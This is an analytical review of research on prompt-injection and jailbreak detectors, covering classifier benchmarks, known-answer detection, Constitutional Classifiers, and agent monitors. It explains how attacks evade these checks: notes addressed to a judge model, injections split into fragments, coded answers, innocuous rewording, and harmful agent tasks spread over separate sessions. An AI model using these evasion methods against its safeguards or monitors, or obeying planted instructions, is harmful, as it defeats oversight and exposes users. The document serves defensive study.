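Translating a prompt and cleaning up its characters help only if the detector would recognise the attack in plain English. That is far from certain for a prompt injection, because the planted instruction may be as ordinary as a request to copy a colleague into an email. It is an injection only because a stranger wrote it and the user did not want it, and the text shows neither fact. Small classifiers such as those Meta and others released in 2024 take only the text as input, but they can still work if injections tend to sound hostile, or at least give orders in a recognisable way.

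### How the classifiers learn

Three well-known examples are a detector from the security company ProtectAI, Meta's Prompt Guard, and PIGuard, which came out of university research. According to Nasr and colleagues, all three are built the same way. Developers take a small BERT-type model, which reads a text and outputs a label instead of writing a reply. They train it on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks until it scores attacks high and everything else low.

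Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, timed such classifiers at about 15 milliseconds per prompt, compared with nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o. (They are not the Li and Liu who wrote *Logit-Gap Steering*.) Most developers keep their training data private, but Li and Liu published theirs for InjecGuard, the detector that later became PIGuard. The training set contains 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets.

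The classifier learns only what separates the two sets of training examples, not what an injection is. Many published injections tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, so the classifier can use the word "ignore" as a clue. If the attacks in a collection also tend to involve scams or dangerous material, it can use a harmful topic as another. Neither clue shows whether a text would redirect a model. When a programmer asked whether to ignore a warning, ProtectAI's detector labelled the question an injection, and Li and Liu found that its attention was concentrated on the word "ignore".

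### NotInject: harmless prompts with suspicious words

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this error. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of injections than in a collection of ordinary prompts. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers then discarded the irrelevant ones, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts using these words, and people checked them. A third of the prompts contained one trigger word, a third contained two, and a third contained three.

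The table shows how often each detector flagged these prompts, other harmless prompts, and real attacks.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
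| GPT-4o, asked to classify | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI's detector flagged the harmless prompts in NotInject, which contain trigger words, almost as often as real attacks. Prompt Guard detected 97.1% of attacks, but that means little because it also flagged nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts outside NotInject. Li and Liu describe 50% accuracy on NotInject as random guessing, but the set contains no attacks, so a detector that flags nothing would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 100% on the set but missed most attacks.

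To reduce false alarms, Li and Liu fed their trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. Since a single word cannot be an attack, each flag was a false alarm. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using those tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch with these texts included. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while the detection rate rose from 76% to 77%. A standard method for reducing such shortcuts did about as well on false alarms but cut detection to 66%.

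The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit to real users, because the same model wrote the new training texts and the test prompts from the same instructions. On other harmless prompts, false alarms fell only from 19% to 14%. Li and Liu had earlier added 435 examples of injections in less common formats, such as tables and log files. That raised false alarms on NotInject from 25% to 36%, so training a classifier on more attacks can make it flag more harmless text.

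Prompt Guard's extreme result may be partly due to Meta's broad definition of an injection. The repository for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version, gives a polite request to recommend one product above all others as an example of the "injection" label. A label that broad could easily cover instructions that users type for themselves. Meta dropped the label from Prompt Guard 2. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the newer models flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions.

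### Attacks that score as safe

A narrower definition reduces false alarms but leaves out injections that never mention earlier instructions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how many of these injections detectors miss, using the second version of ProtectAI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 (86 million and 22 million parameters). Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public collection, then kept that threshold for every other test. This is much like what a company does when it tunes a detector on a clean benchmark and then deploys it.

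Biswas calls the five test sets "shifts", although the first comes from the collection used to set the thresholds. Two of them put an instruction at the end of an email or a table. In the "harmful" set, the instruction inserts a scam or misinformation. In the "hijack" set, it changes the form of the answer, for example to emoji or code. This is harmless in itself but shows that a stranger has taken control of the output.

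| Test set | ProtectAI, version 2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections: missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks: missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Embedded, harmful: missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Embedded, hijack: missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| NotInject: wrongly flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

All three detectors caught most jailbreaks, so they are not weak in general. The larger Prompt Guard also caught 78% of the embedded instructions about scams and misinformation, but only 31% of the hijacks, which Biswas had placed in the same kinds of document.

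Biswas also measured the detectors' confidence that the missed attacks were harmless, which is 1 − p when a detector gives a text probability p of being an attack. This confidence averaged between 0.99 and 1.00 on every test set with enough misses to measure. These attacks would not look borderline, so a defence that sends borderline cases to a person or a stronger model would not pass them on.

The average confidence of 0.99 to 1.00 is less striking than it sounds, because the thresholds guarantee part of it. A missed attack must score below the threshold, which was 0.028 for ProtectAI, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one. The larger Prompt Guard's average confidence therefore had to be at least 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the thresholds, so they did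 not cluster just below them.

Changing the thresholds would not have fixed the classifiers. ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of the harmless emails and tables, or about 80 false alarms a day for an assistant that screens 200 such documents daily. When Biswas reset each threshold to flag only 1% of the harmless documents, the three detectors missed between 96% and 100% of the hijacks. ProtectAI's AUC was 0.42, so a harmless document was more likely than not to score higher than one containing a hijack.

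### Could the detectors have missed the end of the document?

Biswas cut every input at 512 tokens and always put the planted instruction last. In a long document, the cut would have removed the instruction before the detector scored the text, and the test setup would have caused the miss. This did not happen, since the longest of the 250 embedded inputs that Biswas measured had 206 tokens.

The same check showed that the median document was only 19 tokens long, including the planted instruction, which is closer to a sentence or two than to a typical email. The study shows that these detectors miss instructions in very short documents, but it does not test long ones, where a developer has to split the text and score the pieces separately. Biswas also did not try placing the instruction at the start or in the middle of a document.

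### Harmful wording or a document around it

To find out why the detectors failed, Biswas separately varied the instruction's wording (harmful or harmless) and its placement (alone or inside a document). The table shows the average attack probability that each detector assigned.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
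|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

ProtectAI's score for harmlessly worded instructions fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when they were placed inside an email, where a detector that recognised injections should have scored them higher. The added length does not explain the drop. When Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of ordinary document text, the score was 0.007, but with 600 characters of meaningless padding it was 0.600. Coherent text around the instruction seems to lower the score, much as fluent text hides gibberish from a perplexity filter applied to the whole prompt.

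Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of an injection. The larger Prompt Guard's results fit this conclusion, since it gave harmful wording far higher scores in both settings. But ProtectAI's detector scored a harmless instruction more than twice as high as a harmful one when each stood alone. It appears to recognise commands on their own but miss them in a document. The smaller Prompt Guard's average scores are all too low to support much of an explanation.

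These are averages, and some embedded instructions must have scored well above them, since 0.070 is higher than ProtectAI's threshold of 0.028. Biswas also calls this part of the study exploratory, because the idea came from looking at the main results. This part needs repeating with other detectors and documents.

Biswas ran the embedded injections on two small open models with no other defence, and 41% worked on one and 43% on the other. The injections a detector had missed worked about as often as the ones it had caught. ProtectAI's detector had missed about two thirds of the injections that worked, the larger Prompt Guard between 53% and 60%, and the smaller Prompt Guard nearly all.

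### Known-answer detection

Biswas also asked a general language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to judge whether each text contained an injection. It told hijacks apart from harmless documents much better than the classifiers, with an AUC of 0.91, although it missed 80% of hijacks at the threshold set on other prompts. But a language model can follow instructions in the text it inspects. When Biswas added a note addressed to the judge, Qwen's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same note cut the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate from 56% to 4%, presumably because the note was full of words that the classifier associates with attacks.

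Known-answer detection uses a language model's tendency to obey planted text as the test itself. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, describe how it works:

1. The defender picks a random secret, such as seven letters, and tells a detector model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows.
2. The defender adds the email or web page to be checked.
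3. If the secret is missing from the model's answer, the defender treats the text as containing an injection.

If the text is harmless, the model has only one instruction to follow and repeats the secret, but if the text contains an injection, the model should follow the planted instruction instead. The defender tests what the text does to a model, so there is no need to judge trigger words or harmful topics. In principle, the method can catch a polite injection as easily as a hostile one.

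An ordinary model is a poor detector. Choudhary and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, without special training, failed to repeat the secret for 79% to 100% of clean inputs, depending on the task. *DataSentinel* (2025) trains the detector model to repeat the secret when the text is clean and to be especially easy to hijack when the text contains an injection. On the same tests, the trained detector flagged at most 1% of clean inputs and caught every example of an existing handwritten attack.

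### The secret is in the same prompt

The method assumes that an injection that redirects the main model also redirects the detector, and that a redirected detector does not output the secret. The second assumption can fail even if the attacker cannot guess the secret. The detector receives the secret and the attacker's text in one prompt, so planted text can refer to the secret without the attacker knowing it. Choudhary and colleagues wrote injections that affected the detector and the main model differently.

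They express the chance of missing an injection as

P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂ · I

Here ε₁ is the probability that the detector ignores the injection and follows the defender's instruction, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injection. I equals 1 if following the injection produces the secret, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary injection has I = 0, so misses come only from ε₁. DataSentinel's training makes ε₁ very small by making the detector more likely to follow planted text, which also raises ε₂. The training therefore helps an attacker who can make I equal 1.

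In the experiments, the attacker knew the wording of the defender's instruction but not the secret. DataSentinel detected between 1.3% and 12.7% of the adapted injections for six kinds of planted task, and 53.5% for the seventh, text summarisation, which was the task used to train it. Many of the undetected injections also worked. When the planted task was to judge the sentiment of a text, the injection went undetected and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 88.8% of cases, compared with 96% accuracy when the model was given that task directly. The attack's success rate was much lower for other combinations of model and task, down to about 9%.

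The planted text replaced the whole input, so no genuine email surrounded it and competed for the model's attention. Attackers would often lack this advantage in practice.

Choudhary and colleagues also compare DataSentinel with the untrained Mistral model, which missed only 4.5% to 11.7% of the adapted injections, and conclude that the training did not improve robustness. The comparison is misleading because the untrained model achieved its low miss rate by flagging nearly everything, including clean inputs. Their argument about obedience does not depend on this comparison.

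They expect that hiding the detection instruction would not help for long, because an attacker could still write text that distinguishes a request with a fixed answer from an ordinary task, but they did not test this. Nasr and colleagues provide some related evidence from a study of 12 defences, in which they adapted their attacks to each one. They trained a language model by trial and error to write injections that made the main model classify spam when the user had asked about sentiment, or the reverse. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the injections got past DataSentinel every time.

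The example they print redefines the user's task without openly replacing it, which differs from the method Choudhary and colleagues used. Such text is unlikely to stop a detector from repeating a secret as instructed, so it breaks the assumption that whatever redirects the main model must also redirect the detector.

### MELON: running the task twice

MELON, another defence from 2025, also tests what a text does, but by its effect on the model's actions. It runs the model once with the user's request and records which tools the model uses, for example to send a message or delete a file. It then runs the model again with the same retrieved text but replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise. If the second run produces one of the same tool calls, the user's request cannot have been the cause, so MELON flags the text as containing an injection.

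This works only if an injection takes effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues tested an automated search that used no information about MELON, with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) as the assistant, and its attacks still succeeded 76% of the time. The search had happened to find injections that took effect only alongside the real request. When they gave it full information about the defence, it found ways to make injections behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. Human attackers produced another 69 successful injections.

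The 76% is the more worrying figure for a defender who hopes to keep the method secret. An injection that looks like part of the user's task has less effect when that task is absent, so an attacker can defeat the second run without knowing it exists.

### False claims with no instruction

Known-answer detection and MELON both need the planted text to make a model do something, but a false statement can mislead a model without giving it orders. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) considers language models that help investigators examine seized computers, where the suspect may have written much of the material. Given a forged timestamp, the model carries on with the investigator's task but reaches the wrong conclusion. DataSentinel's detector still repeats its secret, so it doesn't flag the timestamp.

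Such a claim does not redirect the model from its task, so it is arguably not a prompt injection. The boundary is blurred, however, because a model might treat a note that a file is irrelevant as an order to skip the file, while a person would treat it as a claim to check.

Evidence on when false claims work is limited and mixed. In one of Breitinger and colleagues' demonstrations, a disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note, posing as the output of an image classifier, that identified the animals as triceratopses. When asked whether there were any rhinos, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model said no and cited the note. This was a single run, and the note also included an instruction to disregard the earlier label, so the demonstration tested a claim and an instruction together. The model also could not view the photographs. When the researchers gave it a way to view them, it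 pointed out that the note contradicted the photographs.

Breitinger and colleagues also cite Thornton (2026), who found that comments claiming code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. In *ALIBI*, by contrast, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) misled four software vulnerability detectors in more than 90% of 125 cases with false claims adapted to each detector. A simple, unadapted claim was far less effective, which suggests that adaptation explains much of the difference from Thornton's result.

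Telling the detectors to distrust comments helped little against these attacks. Filtering the code first, to remove any comment that the visible code could not confirm, helped substantially. This defence does not assume what an attack sounds like, but it needs something to check each claim against, which code provides more often than email does.

### The cost of flagging ordinary instructions

Defenders can reply that almost any text is an attack in some context. Work emails are full of instructions, most of them legitimate. Nasr and colleagues found that many injections that got past trained filters were not obviously harmful, and they say a filter that flagged such texts out of context would raise many more false alarms. Meta likewise states in the model card for *Prompt Guard 86M* that the same input can be benign or malicious depending on the application.

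While building the test, Biswas found that the detectors gave low scores to some requests in the benchmark that supplied the embedded instructions, such as recommending a book. Biswas decided that the detectors were arguably right and removed such requests. Harmless requests are hard to separate from hijacks consistently. Biswas also gives translating a response as a harmless example, yet the hijack set includes instructions to translate the answer. Without those instructions, the miss rate would fall from 69% to 64% for ProtectAI's detector and to 66% for the larger Prompt Guard, so the main finding does not depend on including them.

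Under the standard on its model card, Prompt Guard 2 is not meant to catch hijacks that make no explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, so many of its misses result from a decision about scope. But Meta also tells developers, without that qualification, that the models detect prompt injections, which it defines as inputs that make a model carry out unintended instructions. A developer who relied on that definition would expect much broader protection.

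Meta argues that such a detector is still useful because less determined attackers use common phrases that are easy to catch, and everyone else has to fool both the detector and the model behind it. One of Biswas's experiments supports the second point. A language model rewrote 91 injections as ordinary prose, and for each detector Biswas kept the version of each injection that scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, and ProtectAI's from 65% to 87%. But the share of injections that worked on the target model fell from 38% to between 15% and 20%, because the innocuous wording that helped them evade the detectors also made the model less likely to follow them.

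About 15% of the rewritten injections evaded Prompt Guard and still worked, compared with 16% for ProtectAI. The original wording did better against the same model, at 23% and 29% respectively, although Biswas presents rewriting as a way to produce undetected attacks. An attacker who can query the detector would therefore rewrite only the injections it catches, and a stronger rewriting method might preserve more of their effect.

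## Attacks assumed to be complete in one input (from January 2025)

An attacker can rewrite an injection as ordinary prose but keep it in one text, or split it so that no single message, document or window contains all of it. A split attack can evade any detector that relies on at least one piece looking malicious on its own. Prompt Guard 2, which checks text in 512-token segments, is one such detector.

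### Why the detection unit matters

Suppose a defence divides its input into units u₁, …, uₙ, scores each one with a detector f, and flags the input if any score reaches the threshold t:

max f(uᵢ) ≥ t

The units may be chat messages, retrieved documents or segments of a longer text. A detector that scores all the units together computes f(u₁ + … + uₙ), which can be much higher than the score of any single unit.

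Suppose a service allows operation P and discussion of object Q, but forbids applying P to Q. An attacker can ask the model to apply P to whatever they name in their next message, and then name Q. The model has both messages in its context, so it can combine them into the forbidden request. Either message could easily appear in an innocent conversation, so a detector that flagged either one would also flag harmless users.

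Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define this kind of attack formally. A user splits a harmful aim h into requests q₁, …, qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

where ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". They call this a decomposition attack.

Checking input in small units, as a windowed perplexity filter does, keeps harmless text from hiding an attack, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations.

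### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built against jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For instance, it permits explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples from these rules, and the developers expand the set with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques.

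The system has two classifiers. One reads the prompt before the model answers. The other reads only the response, updates its score after every token, and stops the response if the score crosses a threshold. Sharma and colleagues foresaw that an encoded answer might look harmless to the output classifier, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up coded communication. The defence therefore relies on the harm being recognisable in the prompt alone or in the response alone.

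The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a domain. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

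The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The evidence for this version came from automated tests, not from people trying to break it.

Some participants had already tried splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, but the most successful reports mainly used harmless-sounding paraphrases and very long answers that earned points from the automated grader.

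### Scattered requests and coded answers

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses found in further testing at Anthropic. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a larger harmless text, such as a program, and has the model reassemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so the output classifier receives what seems to be a text about food.

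A coded answer evades the output classifier because the key to the code is in the prompt, which the classifier does not read. In a reconstruction attack, by contrast, the input classifier reads every piece of the request but fails to put the pieces together as the model does. A larger detection unit is therefore not always enough. The detector must also be able to combine what is in it, and a small classifier may do this less well than the model it protects.

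Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it. This addresses coded answers directly, because the classifier can see the key to the code in the prompt. It also helps against reconstruction, because the model often reassembles the request at the start of its answer, in a form resembling the ciphers that the input classifier had learned to block. The team gave its input classifier the whole exchange to read, and the classifier needed no special training for this.

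### How much the exchange classifier helped

Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack the systems, with eight target questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Share of production traffic refused |
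|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The attackers found one vulnerability per 53,000 queries with separate classifiers and one per 113,000 with the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by slightly more than half. The counts are too small to give a good estimate of the size of the improvement. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random across all 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time.

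The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Like the rates, the discovery times suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

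The exchange classifier required 50% more computation than the separate classifiers. The two-stage version reduces this by running a smaller classifier on everything and passing only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations as it writes its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system uses 3.5% as much computation as the separate classifiers.

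In a month of real traffic, the production system flagged 0.05% of queries, and false alarms made up at most that share because some flags may have been correct. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when Cunningham and colleagues implemented the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from reading the prompt and response together.

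People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of their attacks got the system to answer all eight questions. At the exchange classifier's rate, their 198,000 queries would have produced about two vulnerabilities, so finding only one is weak evidence of improvement over that classifier. The team had also replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

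Stronger attackers may succeed even when participants in a bounty programme find few jailbreaks. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### What the attacker loses

Scattering a request and disguising the answer also give the model extra work, which can make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

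This supports the idea that a defence can reduce harm even when it does not stop an attack. Sharma and colleagues argue that people without expertise need reliable answers to many successive questions, because they cannot check the answers themselves. If a project needed ten correct answers, and the model's chance of getting each one right equalled its test score, all ten would be right about 5% of the time without an attack and 0.08% of the time under the milder attack. Real questions are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker can ask again, so these figures only illustrate how errors accumulate.

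Cunningham and colleagues do not rely on this loss as a defence. The two attacks differed by almost 17 percentage points, which suggests to them that attackers could develop others that preserve more of the model's ability. Neither attack used a code that depends on the prompt, so the test did not measure how much that disguise would reduce accuracy.

### Injections in fragments

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent will assemble a prompt injection from pieces. (These are not the Lee and colleagues who wrote *ROK-FORTRESS*.) The attack splits an instruction into two incomplete fragments and adds a cue telling the agent to combine them. All three are placed in long content that the agent retrieves while working for a user. An automated search revises the fragments and the cue after each failed attempt, using up to 129 agent runs per attack.

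The attack succeeded an average of 61.4% of the time across seven models handling email, GitHub projects and Slack messages, with about 8,000 tokens of filler around the fragments. A complete instruction refined by the same kind of search succeeded 32.8% of the time.

The agents had no detector or other input defence, and Lee and colleagues leave tests against stronger defences to future work. The experiment therefore measures how often agents obey a fragmented instruction, but not how often the fragments would get past a filter. They could plausibly evade a filter that reads 512 tokens at a time. Such a filter would need at least 16 windows to cover the filler, and two fragments at random positions would share a window only about once in 16 cases.

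The comparison between 61.4% and 32.8% also changes two things at once, because the complete instructions had no filler around them. A further test on four of the models separated the effects:

| Form of the injection | Success without filler | Success with 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Two fragments and a cue | 0% | 75.3% |

Fragments never worked without filler, but adding filler to complete instructions did not help. The experiments don't show why. Lee and colleagues chose the four models on which their attack gained most, so the 50-point difference with filler is larger than one would expect for models in general.

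Results varied widely even among the original seven models. The fragmented attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and 8.6% on GPT-5.6 Luna. On GPT-4.1 it succeeded 58.0% of the time, barely more than the complete instruction's 56.8%. Success also depended on the search, since an earlier method that places fragments in long text without adapting them succeeded only 5.1% of the time. An attacker who could not practise on a similar agent would therefore probably do much worse.

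A detector might still find something to flag in a single piece. The cue is a deliberately vague instruction, which a classifier could perhaps learn to recognise. Some fragments also contained more of the attack than intended. When Lee and colleagues removed one fragment from successful attacks, the remaining fragment and cue still worked in up to 29.3% of runs, depending on the model and setting, while the cue alone never worked.

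Screening each retrieved document separately would help least when the fragments arrive in different documents. A version of the attack that placed them in separate tool outputs succeeded 40.7% of the time with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. The attackers repeated each fragment three times and added a note encouraging the agent to remember related information, which gives a detector more text to examine. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted this version completely.

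### PromptLocate

A defender can score groups of segments instead of single ones. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, use this to find which part of a text contains an injection after a detector has flagged the text as a whole. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide each sentence wherever two neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning, as measured by their embeddings.
2. Find the shortest opening stretch of the text that a detector flags, and mark its last segment as part of the injection. Remove that segment and repeat until the detector passes what remains.
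3. Look after each marked segment for text that fits badly with what follows, since an injected instruction often comes with its own data.

Suppose a text has eight segments and the injected instruction becomes recognisable at the sixth. The detector passes segments 1 to 4, flags 1 to 6 and passes 1 to 5, so the binary search marks segment 6 after three checks. The method assumes that flagged text stays flagged as more segments are added. This may not be true of some detectors, since Biswas found that surrounding an instruction with coherent text lowered the score from ProtectAI's classifier.

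Jia and colleagues tested DataSentinel, the known-answer detector that checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret. It rarely misjudged complete texts containing one common handwritten attack. When it scored the segments of the same texts one at a time, it missed 81% of those containing injected material. Training it on partial instructions reduced the miss rate to 63%. Much of an injection is evidently unrecognisable in isolation, even to a detector trained on partial instructions.

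They then tested an injection spread over several units. For each of 30 products, they placed three consecutive planted reviews among seven genuine ones and divided the injection between the three. The injection was meant to make a model summarising the reviews output complaints about poor quality.

| Method | Handwritten attack: planted reviews missed / genuine reviews flagged | Optimised attack: planted reviews missed / genuine reviews flagged |
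|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel, each review alone | 69% / 60% | 82% / 19% |
| DataSentinel trained on pieces, each review alone | 32% / 44% | 64% / 68% |
| DataSentinel trained on pieces, reviews grouped | 2% / 1% | 4% / 0% |

The last two rows use the same trained detector, but grouping the reviews nearly eliminated both kinds of error. The grouped method also includes the third step, so the improvement can't all be credited to the search in step two. Each attack had only 90 planted reviews, so a 2% miss rate means about two missed reviews.

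PromptLocate starts only after a detector has flagged the complete text, so it does not solve the detection of divided injections. Jia and colleagues tested it against eight attacks designed to disrupt its search, including one that adds full stops to break the injection into smaller segments, and it still located most of the injected text. But they assumed in every case that detection had already succeeded. An attacker who evades DataSentinel, as Nasr and colleagues did every time, also avoids the search.

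The method is also slow for a filter. It takes 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics processor and 5.8 seconds on a powerful one, which is acceptable for investigating the few texts a detector flags but not for screening every text.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages to a chatbot or agent. Pramod and colleagues built a set of about 6,200 transcripts to test monitors, which are detectors that read an agent's conversation and actions. Each decomposition attack in the set consists of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The table shows how many attacks three versions of a monitor caught with false positives limited to 10%. All three used the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 language model.

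| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition attacks caught | Prompt injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message; judges the action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The full history; judges the agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| The full history; judges what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | No threshold met the limit |

The first two rows differ only in the amount of context, and adding history helped the monitor catch both kinds of attack. But a monitor without history caught 78.4% of the decomposition attacks, so many of them must have contained a step that looked harmful by itself. Pramod and colleagues found that agents often did something clearly harmful several requests before the one that completed the plan. Such transcripts do not fully meet the paper's definition of a decomposition attack, in which every piece is harmless.

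The monitor in the last row did no better than chance on injections, with an AUC of 0.52, probably because the harmless transcripts in the injection set also contain an injection, which the agent refuses. A monitor that judges the text flags both kinds of transcript, while one that judges the agent's actions can separate them. An input filter would be right to flag all of these texts, so the result matters more for systems that monitor agents than for filters that screen documents.

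Detection can also come too early. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the plan. The action monitor with full history flagged within this window in 43% of decomposition attacks. Most of its other flags came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work. The attacks were fixed in advance and mostly written by one model, so none of these figures apply to an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

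Other detectors benefit from history to different degrees. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares scoring each user message alone and together with all the user's earlier messages. Adding the earlier messages raised accuracy from 77.2% to 89.3%, mainly by reducing the share of harmless conversations flagged from 51.2% to 22.0%. Missed attacks fell only from 6.3% to 4.2%.

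*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports the opposite for a detector that compares the gradients a prompt produces inside a model with those typical of unsafe prompts. The detector was best at separating attacks from realistic harmless conversations when it scored one message at a time, and scoring longer stretches made it worse. Its designers developed the underlying method for single prompts, so a defender cannot assume that such a detector will work better with more text.

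*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) proposes a detector designed for conversations. The detector encodes each message separately and then compares the encodings, instead of processing the whole conversation as one long text. It outperformed the alternatives tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations unlike its training data. The paper leaves robustness to adaptive attacks for future work.

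It is also unclear how many attacks over several turns really depend on earlier messages. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites research in which such jailbreaks worked about as well as repeated attempts at a single-message jailbreak. The success rate after k attempts followed

S(k) = A − B · e^(−ck)

where A is the level it approaches and c determines how fast. An attack that succeeds because the user keeps trying may still be complete in one message, and a detector gets a new chance to catch it each time. Counting a user's suspicious attempts might help more against such attacks than interpreting the whole conversation.

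### Pieces in separate conversations

Reading the full conversation does not help if each part of an attack arrives in a separate conversation. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this with 253 harmful tasks for agents, such as tampering with audit records or stealing data. A language model divided each task into about six subtasks. The agent received them one at a time, with its conversation history cleared in between, as if they came from different accounts. The subtasks were connected only through files, databases and other changes the agent had made in its working environment.

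Three safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 4, labelled about 97% of the isolated subtasks harmless. If the remaining 3% were spread at random, a filter that checked every subtask would interrupt about 17% of six-part tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues did not run the classifiers during the attacks, so the agents' own refusals were the only protection.

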